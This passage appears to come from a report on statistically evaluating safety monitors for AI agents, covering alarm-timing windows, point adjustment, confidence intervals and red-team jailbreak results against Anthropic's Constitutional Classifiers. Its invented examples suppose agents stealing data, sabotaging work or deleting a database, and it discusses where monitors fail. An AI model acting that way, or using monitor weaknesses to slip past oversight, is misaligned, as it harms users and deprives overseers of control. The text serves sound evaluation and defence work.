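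Both formulas assume that alarms at different steps are independent, but real alarms tend to clump. Suppose each alarm stays on for four steps, and the detector is in alarm at 5% of steps overall. It hits only about 9% of four-step windows, instead of the 19% expected if alarms were independent, because several flagged steps often fall in the same window. Stuetzle and colleagues found this problem in a simulation of a detector that compared the latest 20 observations with normal data. At moderate false-alarm rates, it did worse than random alarms, even though its underlying test had some power to tell events from normal data. When they drew fresh data for every check, which removed the clumping, the same detector beat random alarms at every false-alarm rate.

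When a detector's alarms come in clumps, a fairer baseline is to score its real alarm times against attack onsets from other runs. This keeps the number of alarms and their clumping the same, and removes only their connection to the attacks.

### False alarms per check, per run and per day

The same reasoning applies to harmless runs. If a detector falsely flags a share *f* of harmless steps, and these errors are independent, then a share 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n* of harmless runs of *n* steps will have at least one false alarm. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step becomes 2% per run when runs have 20 steps, and 18% when they have 200. Over a million harmless runs of 20 steps, the operator would have to deal with almost 20,000 flagged runs.

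The invented detector has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per *run*, which is much harder to achieve than 0.1% per step. For runs of 20 steps, it means one false alarm in about 20,000 steps. Two detectors with a reported rate of "0.1% false alarms" can therefore differ by a factor of 20 in the number of people they disturb.

False alarms can also clump within runs. If a 20-step run sets off the detector because of its topic, the detector may flag every step. When 0.1% of steps are false alarms, the share of runs with a false alarm could be as low as 0.1% if they clump this way, and it is 2% if no run has more than one. The formula gives an estimate for planning, but a tester who has the runs should count the flagged ones.

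Even a rate per run is hard to interpret if runs vary in length or if an agent works around the clock. An agent that takes one step every 20 seconds takes 4,320 steps a day. If 0.1% of steps set off a false alarm, there are about four false alarms a day. If one in 20,000 steps does, there is one every four or five days. Staffing depends on the number of false alarms per day, but a rate per check also depends on how often the detector runs. A developer who doubles the number of checks by adding only ones that are easy to pass halves the rate per check, but the number of false alarms stays the same.

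Raboshchuk, Gómez Quintana and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic detection of alarm sounds in a noisy hospital environment*, published error rates for both audio frames and whole beeps. One of their systems for recognising the beeps of equipment in a neonatal ward had a false-alarm rate of 0.53% per frame. This amounts to 19 seconds per hour, which could be one long false alarm or dozens of short ones. The system's error rate for whole beeps was 34%, although this includes missed beeps as well as false ones. They also allowed a wide timing tolerance, counting a detection if it came within 49% of a beep cycle before or after the start of the cycle. Since the cycles follow one another, these windows cover 98% of the time an alarm sounds, so a detection at almost any moment during an alarm would count.

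A rate per unit of time works well when reported with a chance level. In *A framework for detection and classification of events in neural activity*, Bokil, Pesaran and colleagues predicted monkeys' eye movements from brain recordings. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a quarter of a second before or after a movement. They reported how many predictions the program made per unit of time, right or wrong, and the share of eye movements that the same number of randomly timed predictions would have matched. With *N* predictions, each with a window of length Δ*T*, in a recording of length *T*, that share is *N*Δ*T* / *T*. This matches the earlier formula when alarms are rare, because 1 − (1 − *a*)^*W* is then close to *a* × *W*. The program matched about half of the movements or more, 4.5 to 6.5 times the chance share, depending on the type of recording.

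### Solar storms with five tolerances

Lee and March (2026), in *PISCES*, show how much the window alone can change the scores. Their program looks for disturbances in the solar wind (the stream of particles from the Sun) that may disrupt satellites and power grids. It examines overlapping one-hour stretches of data, one ending each minute, and flags those that look unusual. The test covers 2018 to 2024, with almost 3 million stretches and 848 catalogued events.

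Lee and March counted a stretch as part of an event if it fell within a set tolerance of the catalogued time. They chose three hours because the catalogue's times are uncertain by one or two hours, then rescored the same alarms with other tolerances. The table's last column, added for this report, divides precision by the share of stretches that count as events, so random alarms would score 1.

| Tolerance | Stretches that count as events | Share of these flagged | False-alarm ratio | Events detected | Precision relative to chance |
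|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ± 0.5 hours | 5.7% | 7.9% | 0.557 | 61 | 7.8 |
| ± 1 hour | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0.521 | 82 | 6.8 |
| ± 2 hours | 9.5% | 6.2% | 0.422 | 130 | 6.1 |
| ± 3 hours | 11.9% | 5.6% | 0.352 | 155 | 5.4 |
| ± 6 hours | 18.3% | 4.5% | 0.188 | 201 | 4.4 |

With a wider tolerance, the program appears to detect more than three times as many events, and the share of its alarms that are false drops by two thirds, but the detection rate per stretch falls from 7.9% to 4.5%. The rates in the table imply about 30,000 flagged stretches at every tolerance. Going from half an hour to six hours turned about 11,000 of these from false alarms into correct ones, so the false-alarm ratio had to fall. The number of detected events could not fall, because a wider window contains every alarm that a narrower one does. The detection rate per stretch fell because the change also turned some 374,000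 stretches into parts of events, and the program had flagged only 3% of those.

None of these score changes came from a change in the program. Random alarms would also have benefited from the wider tolerance, with their false-alarm ratio falling from 0.943 to 0.817. The program's precision therefore fell from 7.8 times the chance level to 4.4 times. The widest tolerance gives the lowest false-alarm ratio but the smallest advantage over chance. The count of detected events needs its own chance level, which depends on how the alarms cluster.

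The length of the event matters in the same way. For a second version of the program, the labels covered 26 hours for each coronal mass ejection (a cloud of plasma that can take a day to pass) and about five hours for each shock or fast stream. The program detected 69% of the ejections, 25% of the shocks and 11% of the streams. Lee and March warn against comparing these rates directly, because longer targets are easier to detect.

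### Point adjustment

Researchers who look for anomalies in sensor readings or server loads have argued about this problem for years, because a single fault can last for hundreds of readings. For a long time they usually used *point adjustment*. If a program flags any reading in an anomalous stretch, the scorer treats the whole stretch as flagged, then calculates precision, detection rate and F1 reading by reading. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the rationale that one correct flag is enough for a human operator to look at the stretch and find the rest.

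Although the rationale is reasonable, the adjustment can give a high score to a program that flags readings at random. Suppose 1,000 readings include one anomaly that spans 100 readings, and a program flags 5% of readings at random. On average it flags 5 anomalous readings and 45 normal ones, so its precision is 10%, its detection rate is 5% and its F1 is 0.07. The chance that at least one flag lands in the anomaly is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. When that happens, the adjustment counts all 100 anomalous readings as detected. With the same 45 false flags, precision rises to 69%, the detection rate to 100% and F1 to 0.82.

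Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores can reach a near-perfect F1 with point adjustment (recounted in Lyu, *Did We Actually Fix It?*, 2026). Under some configurations, random guessing even beats the leading models, according to *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025). Point adjustment also gives the same credit for flagging the last reading of an anomaly as for flagging the first, and *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) calls it "too forgiving" partly for that reason. A test of a safety detector would have the same flaw if it scored steps instead of events and credited all forty steps of a data theft after one alarm.

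The simplest fixes change what the scorer counts. *Navigating the Metric Maze* suggests calculating precision before the adjustment, which leaves it at 10% in the example and lowers F1 to 0.18. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) counts each anomalous stretch once, however long it lasts. The example then has one detected anomaly and 45 false flags, so precision is about 2%. The same benchmark describes a rule that gives credit only for a flag within *k* readings of the start, which is the same as the reaction-time window. Another variant requires the program to flag a minimum percentage of the stretch. This keeps scattered random flags from earning credit, but it would also deny credit to a safety detector that raises one alarm at the onset and stops the agent.

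Lyu tested whether the replacement measures resist random detectors on six public benchmarks. They did when the random detector had only one attempt. Even under the weakest measure, it came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the data series. When it could try several times and report only its best attempt, it came that close on a quarter of the series after three attempts under the weakest measure, and after 9 to 11 attempts under measures based on the ROC curve. Results for measures based on precision and detection rate barely changed, except on one benchmark. Repeated attempts follow the same formula as repeated steps. Something that happens by luck 11% of the time happens at least once in three independent attempts 30% of the time. A developer who tries several thresholds or windows and publishes the best result gains in the same way.

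### Scores for overlap and near misses

A more ambitious reply redefines precision and detection rate for anomalies that last. *Precision and Recall for Time Series* (2018) introduced these *range-based* measures. In the form set out in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), the score for each real anomaly is

α × (1 if any flag touches it, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share of it that the flags cover)

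The covered share can give more weight to early readings, and the scorer reduces it when the flags form separate groups. With α = 0.5 and equal weights, a program that flags only the first of ten anomalous readings scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. If α is 0.9, it scores 0.91.

These measures suit someone who wants to know how long a fault lasted. For a detector that only has to alert someone, coverage after the first alarm has little value, and the choice of α can affect the score more than the detector does. Range-based precision also doesn't measure delay. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* gives the example of an anomaly that spans four readings. A program that flags only the first reading and one that flags only the last both have a precision of 1. The weighted detection rate can distinguish these programs, so neither number is safe to publish alone.

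Others keep the window but vary the credit within it. The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, described in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (2015), counts only the earliest alarm in each window and gives it more credit the earlier it comes. It penalizes an alarm just after the window less than one long after it. This scoring matches what an operator wants, but the benchmark's rule for window length ignores how quickly the operator can react. The recommended length is 10% of the data divided by the number of anomalies (*No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper*, 2019). An agent run with one attack would therefore get a window of 2 steps if it lasted 20 steps and 20 steps if it lasted 200, even if the operator's reaction time were the same in both. *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) also objects that the scoring function is not clearly defined for every situation.

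Salles, Reis and colleagues (2023), in *SoftED*, found that the automatic rule produced windows of anything from 0 to 12,626 observations across four collections of data. They let the user set the tolerance instead. An alarm at the exact time of the event earns full credit, and the credit falls in a straight line to zero at the edge of the tolerance:

credit = 1 − (distance from the event / tolerance), but never less than 0

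With a tolerance of four steps, an alarm one step from the event earns 0.75 and an alarm three steps away earns 0.25. The remaining 0.25 or 0.75 counts as a false alarm. Only the alarm closest to each event can earn credit, so a burst of alarms earns no extra credit.

Salles and colleagues found that giving graded credit for near misses, instead of accepting only exact matches, changed which detector ranked first in 31% of the data series. Scores also rose as the tolerance widened from 15 observations to 60, so graded scores still need to be compared with the score expected by chance.

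SoftED's main weakness for safety work is that it gives early and late alarms the same score. Salles and colleagues asked 13 specialists in oil exploration, public health and weather to compare two detectors whose alarms were equally far from the event, one before it and one after. Twelve preferred the early one, but both scored 0.87 under SoftED. Salles and colleagues reply that their detectors analysed the complete data afterwards, so a mark before the event was not a real warning. This is a fair defence of their own experiment, but it doesn't apply to a detector that runs live. If an agent deletes a database at step 16, alarms at steps 15 and 17 get the same score, although only the first could have saved the data. The average score is also ambiguous, because a mean of 0.5 could come from perfect timing on half of the attacks and no alarms on the rest, or from alarms that were all two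 steps off.

### Reporting a windowed score

For a detector that has to trigger a response, a window with sharp edges is easier to interpret than graded credit if the testers base its length on measured response times and fix it before they see any results. If they choose it afterwards, they can pick whichever window favours their detector.

The report can still show the other window lengths, because operators differ in how fast they respond. For the invented test, suppose every attack run has 10 harmless steps before the onset and at least 20 steps from the onset on, and the first alarms arrive as follows.

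| Window, including the onset step | First alarms inside | On-time detection rate | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 50 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 2 steps | 84 | 42% | 1.2% |
| **4 steps (fixed in advance)** | **118** | **59%** | **2.3%** |
| 8 steps | 140 | 70% | 4.5% |
| 20 steps | 158 | 79% | 10.9% |

The chance level depends on which alarm rate is used. The detector almost never fires in harmless runs, and that rate would put the chance level for four steps at about 0.01%. The table uses the higher rate from the attack runs, where the detector fired before the onset 12 times out of 200, or about 0.6% per step. If those 12 alarms were responses to real preparations, the table overstates the role of luck, but the higher rate is the safer choice until someone checks them.

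Some researchers correct the score for chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the standard correction, (score − chance) / (maximum − chance), which gives 0 for random alarms and 1 for perfect ones. It lowers the 59% to 58% and the 79% to 76%. A detector that fires at random at 5% of steps would score 38% for the 20-step window before correction and 0 after. The corrected score is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator also needs the raw rate because it includes attacks caught by luck. Where no formula gives the chance level, testers can estimate it by running a random detector through the same scoring code, as *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) did with an average of five random draws.

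A simple rule can be harder to beat than a random baseline. Lee and March also scored each stretch of solar wind by how far its readings differed from their usual values, without using a trained model. Averaged over all thresholds, this rule's precision was 0.341, compared with 0.322 for the program in the tolerance table. At the chosen threshold, however, the rule detected only 10% of events, while the program detected 18%.

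In the invented results, the share of attacks caught in time rises steeply up to four steps and more slowly after that. An operator who can allow only two steps should expect to catch 42% of attacks in time, and one who can allow eight should expect to catch 70%.

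## Confidence intervals when there are few events or few errors

The invented detector caught 170 of 200 attacks, but it might well have caught 165 or 176 of another 200 from the same sources. A *confidence interval* is a range around the measured rate that allows for this random variation. If we repeated the test many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

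The textbook method takes the measured rate *p̂* from *n* runs and goes 1.96 standard errors to either side:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

For 170 out of 200, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 80.1% to 89.9%, which is reasonable. The method assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve around the true rate, and it estimates the curve's width from the measured rate. Both the assumption and the estimate fail near 0% or 100%. For attacker A's runs, with 39 of 40 caught, the method gives an interval from 92.7% to 102.3%.

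The standard confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using the bell curve for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the condition under which this interval runs past 0% or 100%. It follows from that condition that, in a test of 20 or more runs, the interval does so whenever the detector makes one, two or three errors. With no errors, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width.

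Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 1% and testers try 100 attacks. In 37% of such tests, the detector misses none (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37), so the 95% Wald interval for the miss rate is 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate in only about 63% of tests.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The *Wilson interval* dates from 1927. For each candidate true rate *p*, it uses the spread that *p* itself would produce, and it keeps every *p* for which

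|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), with *z* = 1.96

Squaring both sides and solving for *p* gives the two limits, here in the form that *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses for rates of unsafe answers:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ± *z* / (1 + *z*²/*n*) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)

For 170 catches out of 200, the interval is centred on 84.3% and extends 4.9 points either side, from 79.4% to 89.3%. The centre is slightly below 85% because the formula moves it towards 50%, as if the testers had added about two catches and two misses.

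The *Clopper-Pearson interval* (1934) uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. If *x* is the observed count and *X* the count in a repeated test, the limits solve

P(*X* ≥ *x*) = 0.025 at the lower limit, and P(*X* ≤ *x*) = 0.025 at the upper limit

In a spreadsheet, the 95% Clopper–Pearson limits for a proportion *x*/*n* are BETA.INV(0.025, *x*, *n* − *x* + 1) and BETA.INV(0.975, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*). The lower limit is 0 when *x* is 0, and the upper limit is 1 when *x* equals *n*.

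A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the distribution for the rate after the test is Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*), and the 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution.

| Invented test | Rate | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
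| Attacks caught, 170 / 200 | 85% | 80.1–89.9% | 79.4–89.3% | 79.3–89.6% | 79.4–89.3% |
| Caught on time, 118 / 200 | 59% | 52.2–65.8% | 52.1–65.6% | 51.8–65.9% | 52.1–65.6% |
| Attacker A, 39 / 40 | 97.5% | 92.7–102.3% | 87.1–99.6% | 86.8–99.9% | 87.1–99.4% |
| Sabotage, 3 / 10 | 30% | 1.6–58.4% | 10.8–60.3% | 6.7–65.2% | 10.9–61.0% |
| False alarms, 20 / 20,000 | 0.1% | 0.056–0.144% | 0.065–0.154% | 0.061–0.154% | 0.065–0.154% |

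A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee makes it wider. The Wilson interval comes close to 95% on average over many possible rates but can fall short at particular ones. The Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if you accept the prior, which is how most people wrongly interpret a confidence interval. A uniform prior assigns a 99% probability to a false-alarm rate above 1%, which is implausible for a detector that its developers have already tuned to 0.1%. With 20,000 harmless runs, the prior hardly affects the interval.

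A 95% Wilson interval can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time when errors are very rare. Suppose the true rate is so low that a test produces 0.17 errors on average. About 16% of such tests will have at least one error. Even a single error puts Wilson's lower limit at 0.177 expected errors, just above the true value, so the interval misses the true rate in all of those tests and its actual coverage is about 84%. Clopper-Pearson is therefore safer for false alarms and other very rare errors, while Wilson is fine for a detection rate of 85%.

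The uncertainty in the false-alarm rate matters more to the operator than uncertainty in the detection rate. The interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.061% to 0.154%, which means about 610 to 1,540 false alarms in a million runs. If the detector catches 85 attacks in those runs, its precision would be about 12% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one.

### Simulated tests with a known answer

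Checking an interval method requires knowing the true success rate, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulated data. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate.

With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which redraws the test results at random to see how much the rate varies, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

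The 92.5% coverage is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, few of which are as extreme as a good detector's error rate. At a true rate of 1%, coverage with 100 runs is only about 63%, as the earlier example showed. The design also favours the Bayesian interval, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution as its prior. But when Bowyer and colleagues repeated the experiments with mismatched priors, the Bayesian interval's coverage generally didn't drop below the textbook method's.

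Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached a similar conclusion for tests with fewer than 100 cases, using invented distributions and random subsets of real benchmark results. He recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes/no rate and "strongly" advises against the bootstrap. His software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 cases, so it would report none for the ten sabotage runs in the invented test.

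The textbook interval works well when both outcomes occur many times. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) on a Claude model. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without detectors and 4.4% of the time with them. For the 4.4% rate, or 440 successes, the textbook and Wilson intervals both run from 4.0% to 4.8%.

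### When the detector makes no errors

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean test rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The upper limit therefore solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this approximation the *rule of three*. After 100 runs with no errors, the error rate could still be 3%.

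This limit is one-sided, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.7 / *n*. For zero successes in 998 trials, *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) gives a one-sided limit of 0.300% and a two-sided limit of 0.369%. A report should state which one it uses, since the two-sided limit is almost a quarter higher.

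To rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or higher with 95% confidence, testers need 2,995 runs without a false alarm (ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), rounded up). If there is one false alarm, they need about 4,740 runs, and if there are two, about 6,300.

Testers have to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose they plan 2,995 runs, see one false alarm, and extend the test to 4,740 runs in the hope of meeting the standard that allows one. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the first stage with no false alarms. It has a 15% chance of producing exactly one in that stage, and then a 17% chance of producing no more in the remaining runs. Its total chance of passing is therefore 7.6%, so the test no longer provides 95% confidence.

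Requiring zero false alarms also fails many good detectors. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of producing none in 2,995 runs. At a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. Testers who expect a rate close to the limit should plan a larger test that allows some errors.

For a detection rate *p* well away from 0% and 100%, testers need about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *w*² attacks to estimate the rate to within *w* with 95% confidence. For a rate near 85%, this means about 200 attacks for a margin of 5 points and about 1,200 for a margin of 2 points.

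A test that finds no failures may not rule out much, as Anthropic's first bug bounty for Constitutional Classifiers shows. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get a guarded Claude model to answer all ten forbidden questions. If each hour counts as a trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours.

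Anthropic then ran a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. In an estimated 3,700 hours, the 339 participants who each passed at least one question produced one universal jailbreak and one borderline case. These results are well within the range that the earlier clean result allowed, though the comparison is rough because hours spent by one attacker are not independent trials. Participants in the demo also saw immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, which made attacks easier to refine.

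### How much a clean red-team test proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The paper compares two hypotheses: the model produces harmful output at some rate *p*, or at half that rate. The weight of a clean test is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

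[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

A likelihood ratio of 1 means no evidence either way. AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If *p* is 1%, making no errors on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.073, which shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If *p* is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the odds shift by a factor of only 1.3.

The required number of prompts is inversely proportional to the rate *p*. Shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts when *p* is 1% and about 4,600 when it is 0.1%. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot shift the odds even twofold for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that a safety claim about harms that rare needs support from another kind of evidence.

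She also finds that, at a rate of 1%, seeing no failures in 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as seeing one. Both results favour the lower rate, because the expected number of failures is 5.2 at the higher rate and 2.6 at the lower one. At 0.1%, one failure favours the higher rate and provides 1.7 times as much evidence as no failures.

A better attack can replace a larger sample. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against both systems, its failure provides no evidence. Kaur chose these rates for illustration. Estimating them for a real campaign would require systems already known to be safe or unsafe, which are hard to get for rare harms.

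All of these calculations assume roughly independent trials, and the upper limit can be far too low when that assumption fails. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a program that screens plans for editing human genomes. The program refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are independent, the one-sided upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals is 1.03%. But 280 of them were the same template with a different gene name filled in, and the whole set came from three templates. If the set counts as only three independent cases, the limit is 63.2%.

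The testers publish both limits and don't claim that either is guaranteed to hold in real use. The smaller limit assumes that each gene name adds new information, and the larger one assumes that changing the name adds none, so the two mark the extremes. Neither limit covers requests unlike the three templates.

### The bootstrap at 0% and 100%

The bootstrap treats the test results as the whole population. It draws *n* results from them at random, with replacement, calculates the error rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these rates. If the test results contain no errors, every redrawn set also contains none, and the interval is 0% to 0%.

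This mistake appears in a table in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), which includes a false-alarm rate of 0.0% with a bootstrap interval of 0.0% to 0.0%. A reader can't tell from this interval how many runs were tested. With 63 runs and no false alarms, the exact two-sided upper limit would be 5.7%, compared with 0.12% for 3,000 runs.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) examines corrections to the inner workings of language models. One condition for approval was that the upper confidence limit on the rate at which corrections broke something be at most 5%. No breaks occurred in 211 cases. The bootstrap limit, which the plan had specified, was 0.0000, while the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is 1.41%. Both limits meet the condition, but the paper calls the original pass "uninformative as written" because zero breaks in only ten cases would also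 have passed under the bootstrap.

The problem doesn't vanish with the first error. For one miss in 200 attacks, the bootstrap's upper limit is 1.5%, while Clopper-Pearson's is 2.8%.

Some evaluations handle this well. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) omits bootstrap intervals for areas under the ROC curve close to 1, where they are unreliable. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) uses exact (Clopper-Pearson) intervals for a detector of unauthorised AI agents on company computers. The detector found all 12 agents and flagged none of 9 harmless programs, so its detection rate and precision were both 100%. The intervals are 73.5% to 100% for the detection rate and 0% to 33.6% for the false-alarm rate.

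Even these wide intervals account only for sampling error. The paper says the perfect score overstates the detector's accuracy, because two detections recurred in only three of five repeats, some test cases had already been used to correct the detector's mistakes, and every scan ran within seconds of the agent starting, when conditions were favourable.

### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of Anthropic's detectors by how often paid red-teamers found a "high-risk vulnerability". This is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, where "useful" means at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answers. The counts are tiny compared with the number of queries, so they suit a *Poisson* interval, the equivalent of Clopper-Pearson for rare events in a large number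 of trials. For *k* events, the limits on the expected count are

lower = CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2*k*) / 2, upper = CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2*k* + 2) / 2

Dividing by the number of queries turns them into rates. The last two columns below are calculations from the published counts.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per million queries | Exact 95% interval | One-sided *p* against the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
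| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 | |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 | 0.11 |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 | 0.15 |

The *p*-values come from an exact test. The last-generation system and the exchange classifier had 15 vulnerabilities between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of their combined queries. If the two systems were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier. The probability that it would have two or fewer of the 15 is then 0.249. The same calculation for the last-generation and production-grade systems, which had 14 vulnerabilities between them, gives 0.149, with the production-grade system receiving 22.2% of the queries.

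None of the three newer systems differs significantly from the old one at the usual 0.05 level on these counts. Cunningham and colleagues report 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt for the exchange classifier than for the previous generation. The published counts give a ratio of 2.1, with an exact 95% interval from 0.5 to 19, so the exchange classifier could also have twice as many vulnerabilities per attempt.

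The evidence for the order among the newer systems is even weaker. If the production-grade system and the two-stage cascade were equally robust, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the former about half the time. The counts therefore don't show that the production-grade system is the most robust of the four.

The counts do weakly suggest an improvement over the last generation. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which gives a one-sided *p* of 0.045 against the old system. This is suggestive at most, because the systems were grouped after looking at the results. The production-grade system's result was limited mainly by too few queries. At the same rate, 695,000 queries would have turned up three or four vulnerabilities, which gives a *p* of 0.01 to 0.025 against the old system's 13.

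Even with more queries, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the detector, because the systems guarded different Claude models and the organisers changed the questions and bounties before testing the two-stage cascade. Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of guarded model matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Attempts by the same attacker also resemble one another, so intervals that accounted for this would probably be wider than those in the table.

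The paper also reports red-teaming results as evidence of robustness. Red-teamers found four attacks that got the last-generation system to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours on average. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the other two systems within the bounty programme. These results are consistent with an improvement, but if the true rates were equal, a split of four in 695,000 queries and none in 198,000 would still happen by chance 37% of the time. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

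Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the only vulnerability in the production-grade system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum time of any system. But the shortest of 13 times from one system will usually be lower than a single time from another, even when attacks on both are equally hard to find.

The evidence on computing power and false alarms is much stronger. The production-grade system needs about 3.5% of the computing power that the last generation used. In a month of "shadow" operation on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries. If there were ten million queries that month, the 95% confidence interval for the flag rate would be 0.049% to 0.051%. Some flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate should be slightly lower than the flag rate.

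The paper contrasts this 0.05% with 0.38% for the system from 2025. According to Anthropic's post from that year, 0.38 points was the *increase* in refusals caused by the classifiers in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and it was not statistically significant. A standard confidence interval centred on 0.38 that includes zero must also extend to at least 0.76, so the sample could not rule out an increase twice as large. The paper's own table gives a better comparison, in which the last generation refused 0.073% of production queries, the exchange classifier 0.038% and the two-stage cascade 0.036%. At 0.05%, the production-grade system refused fewer queries than the last generation but more than the other two.

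### Thresholds set on a few harmless runs

The intervals so far assume a fixed threshold. When developers choose the threshold from a sample of harmless runs, chance variation in that sample affects every later result.

Suppose a developer scores 100 harmless runs and sets the threshold at the second-highest score, so that only one run lies above it. The false-alarm rate on these runs is 1%, but on new runs from the same source it will average about 2%. The true rate varies widely between thresholds set this way, falling between 0.24% and 5.4% in 95% of cases. In general, if *m* of *n* harmless runs lie above a threshold set at the next score down, the expected rate on new runs is (*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

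If the developer uses the highest score as the threshold instead, the average false-alarm rate falls to 1 / 101, just under 1%. *Conformal* methods use this kind of counting, and they guarantee the average rate over many calibrations rather than the rate of any one threshold. The developer needs 299 harmless runs to be 95% sure that a threshold at the highest score has a false-alarm rate below 1%. For a rate below 0.1%, the number is again 2,995.

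Ali and colleagues tested classifiers for toxin-like proteins on a dataset with 362 harmless sequences. Each false alarm changed the false-alarm rate by 0.276 percentage points, so they could not set the rate to exactly 1% and used 1.105%. At that setting, one classifier caught 53.9% of the toxin-like sequences. When they chose the threshold again in each bootstrap sample, the confidence interval for this detection rate ran from 2% to 91%. An interval calculated with a fixed threshold would have left out most of that uncertainty.

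Setting the threshold on the same harmless cases used to measure the false-alarm rate also hides the uncertainty in that rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) set thresholds this way for detectors of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads), with a target of 1% false alarms. The paper acknowledges that this favours the detectors, since a deployment would have to fix the threshold in advance. If the invented detector's threshold had been set on its 20,000 harmless test runs, its 0.1% false-alarm rate would only show the rate its developers had chosen.

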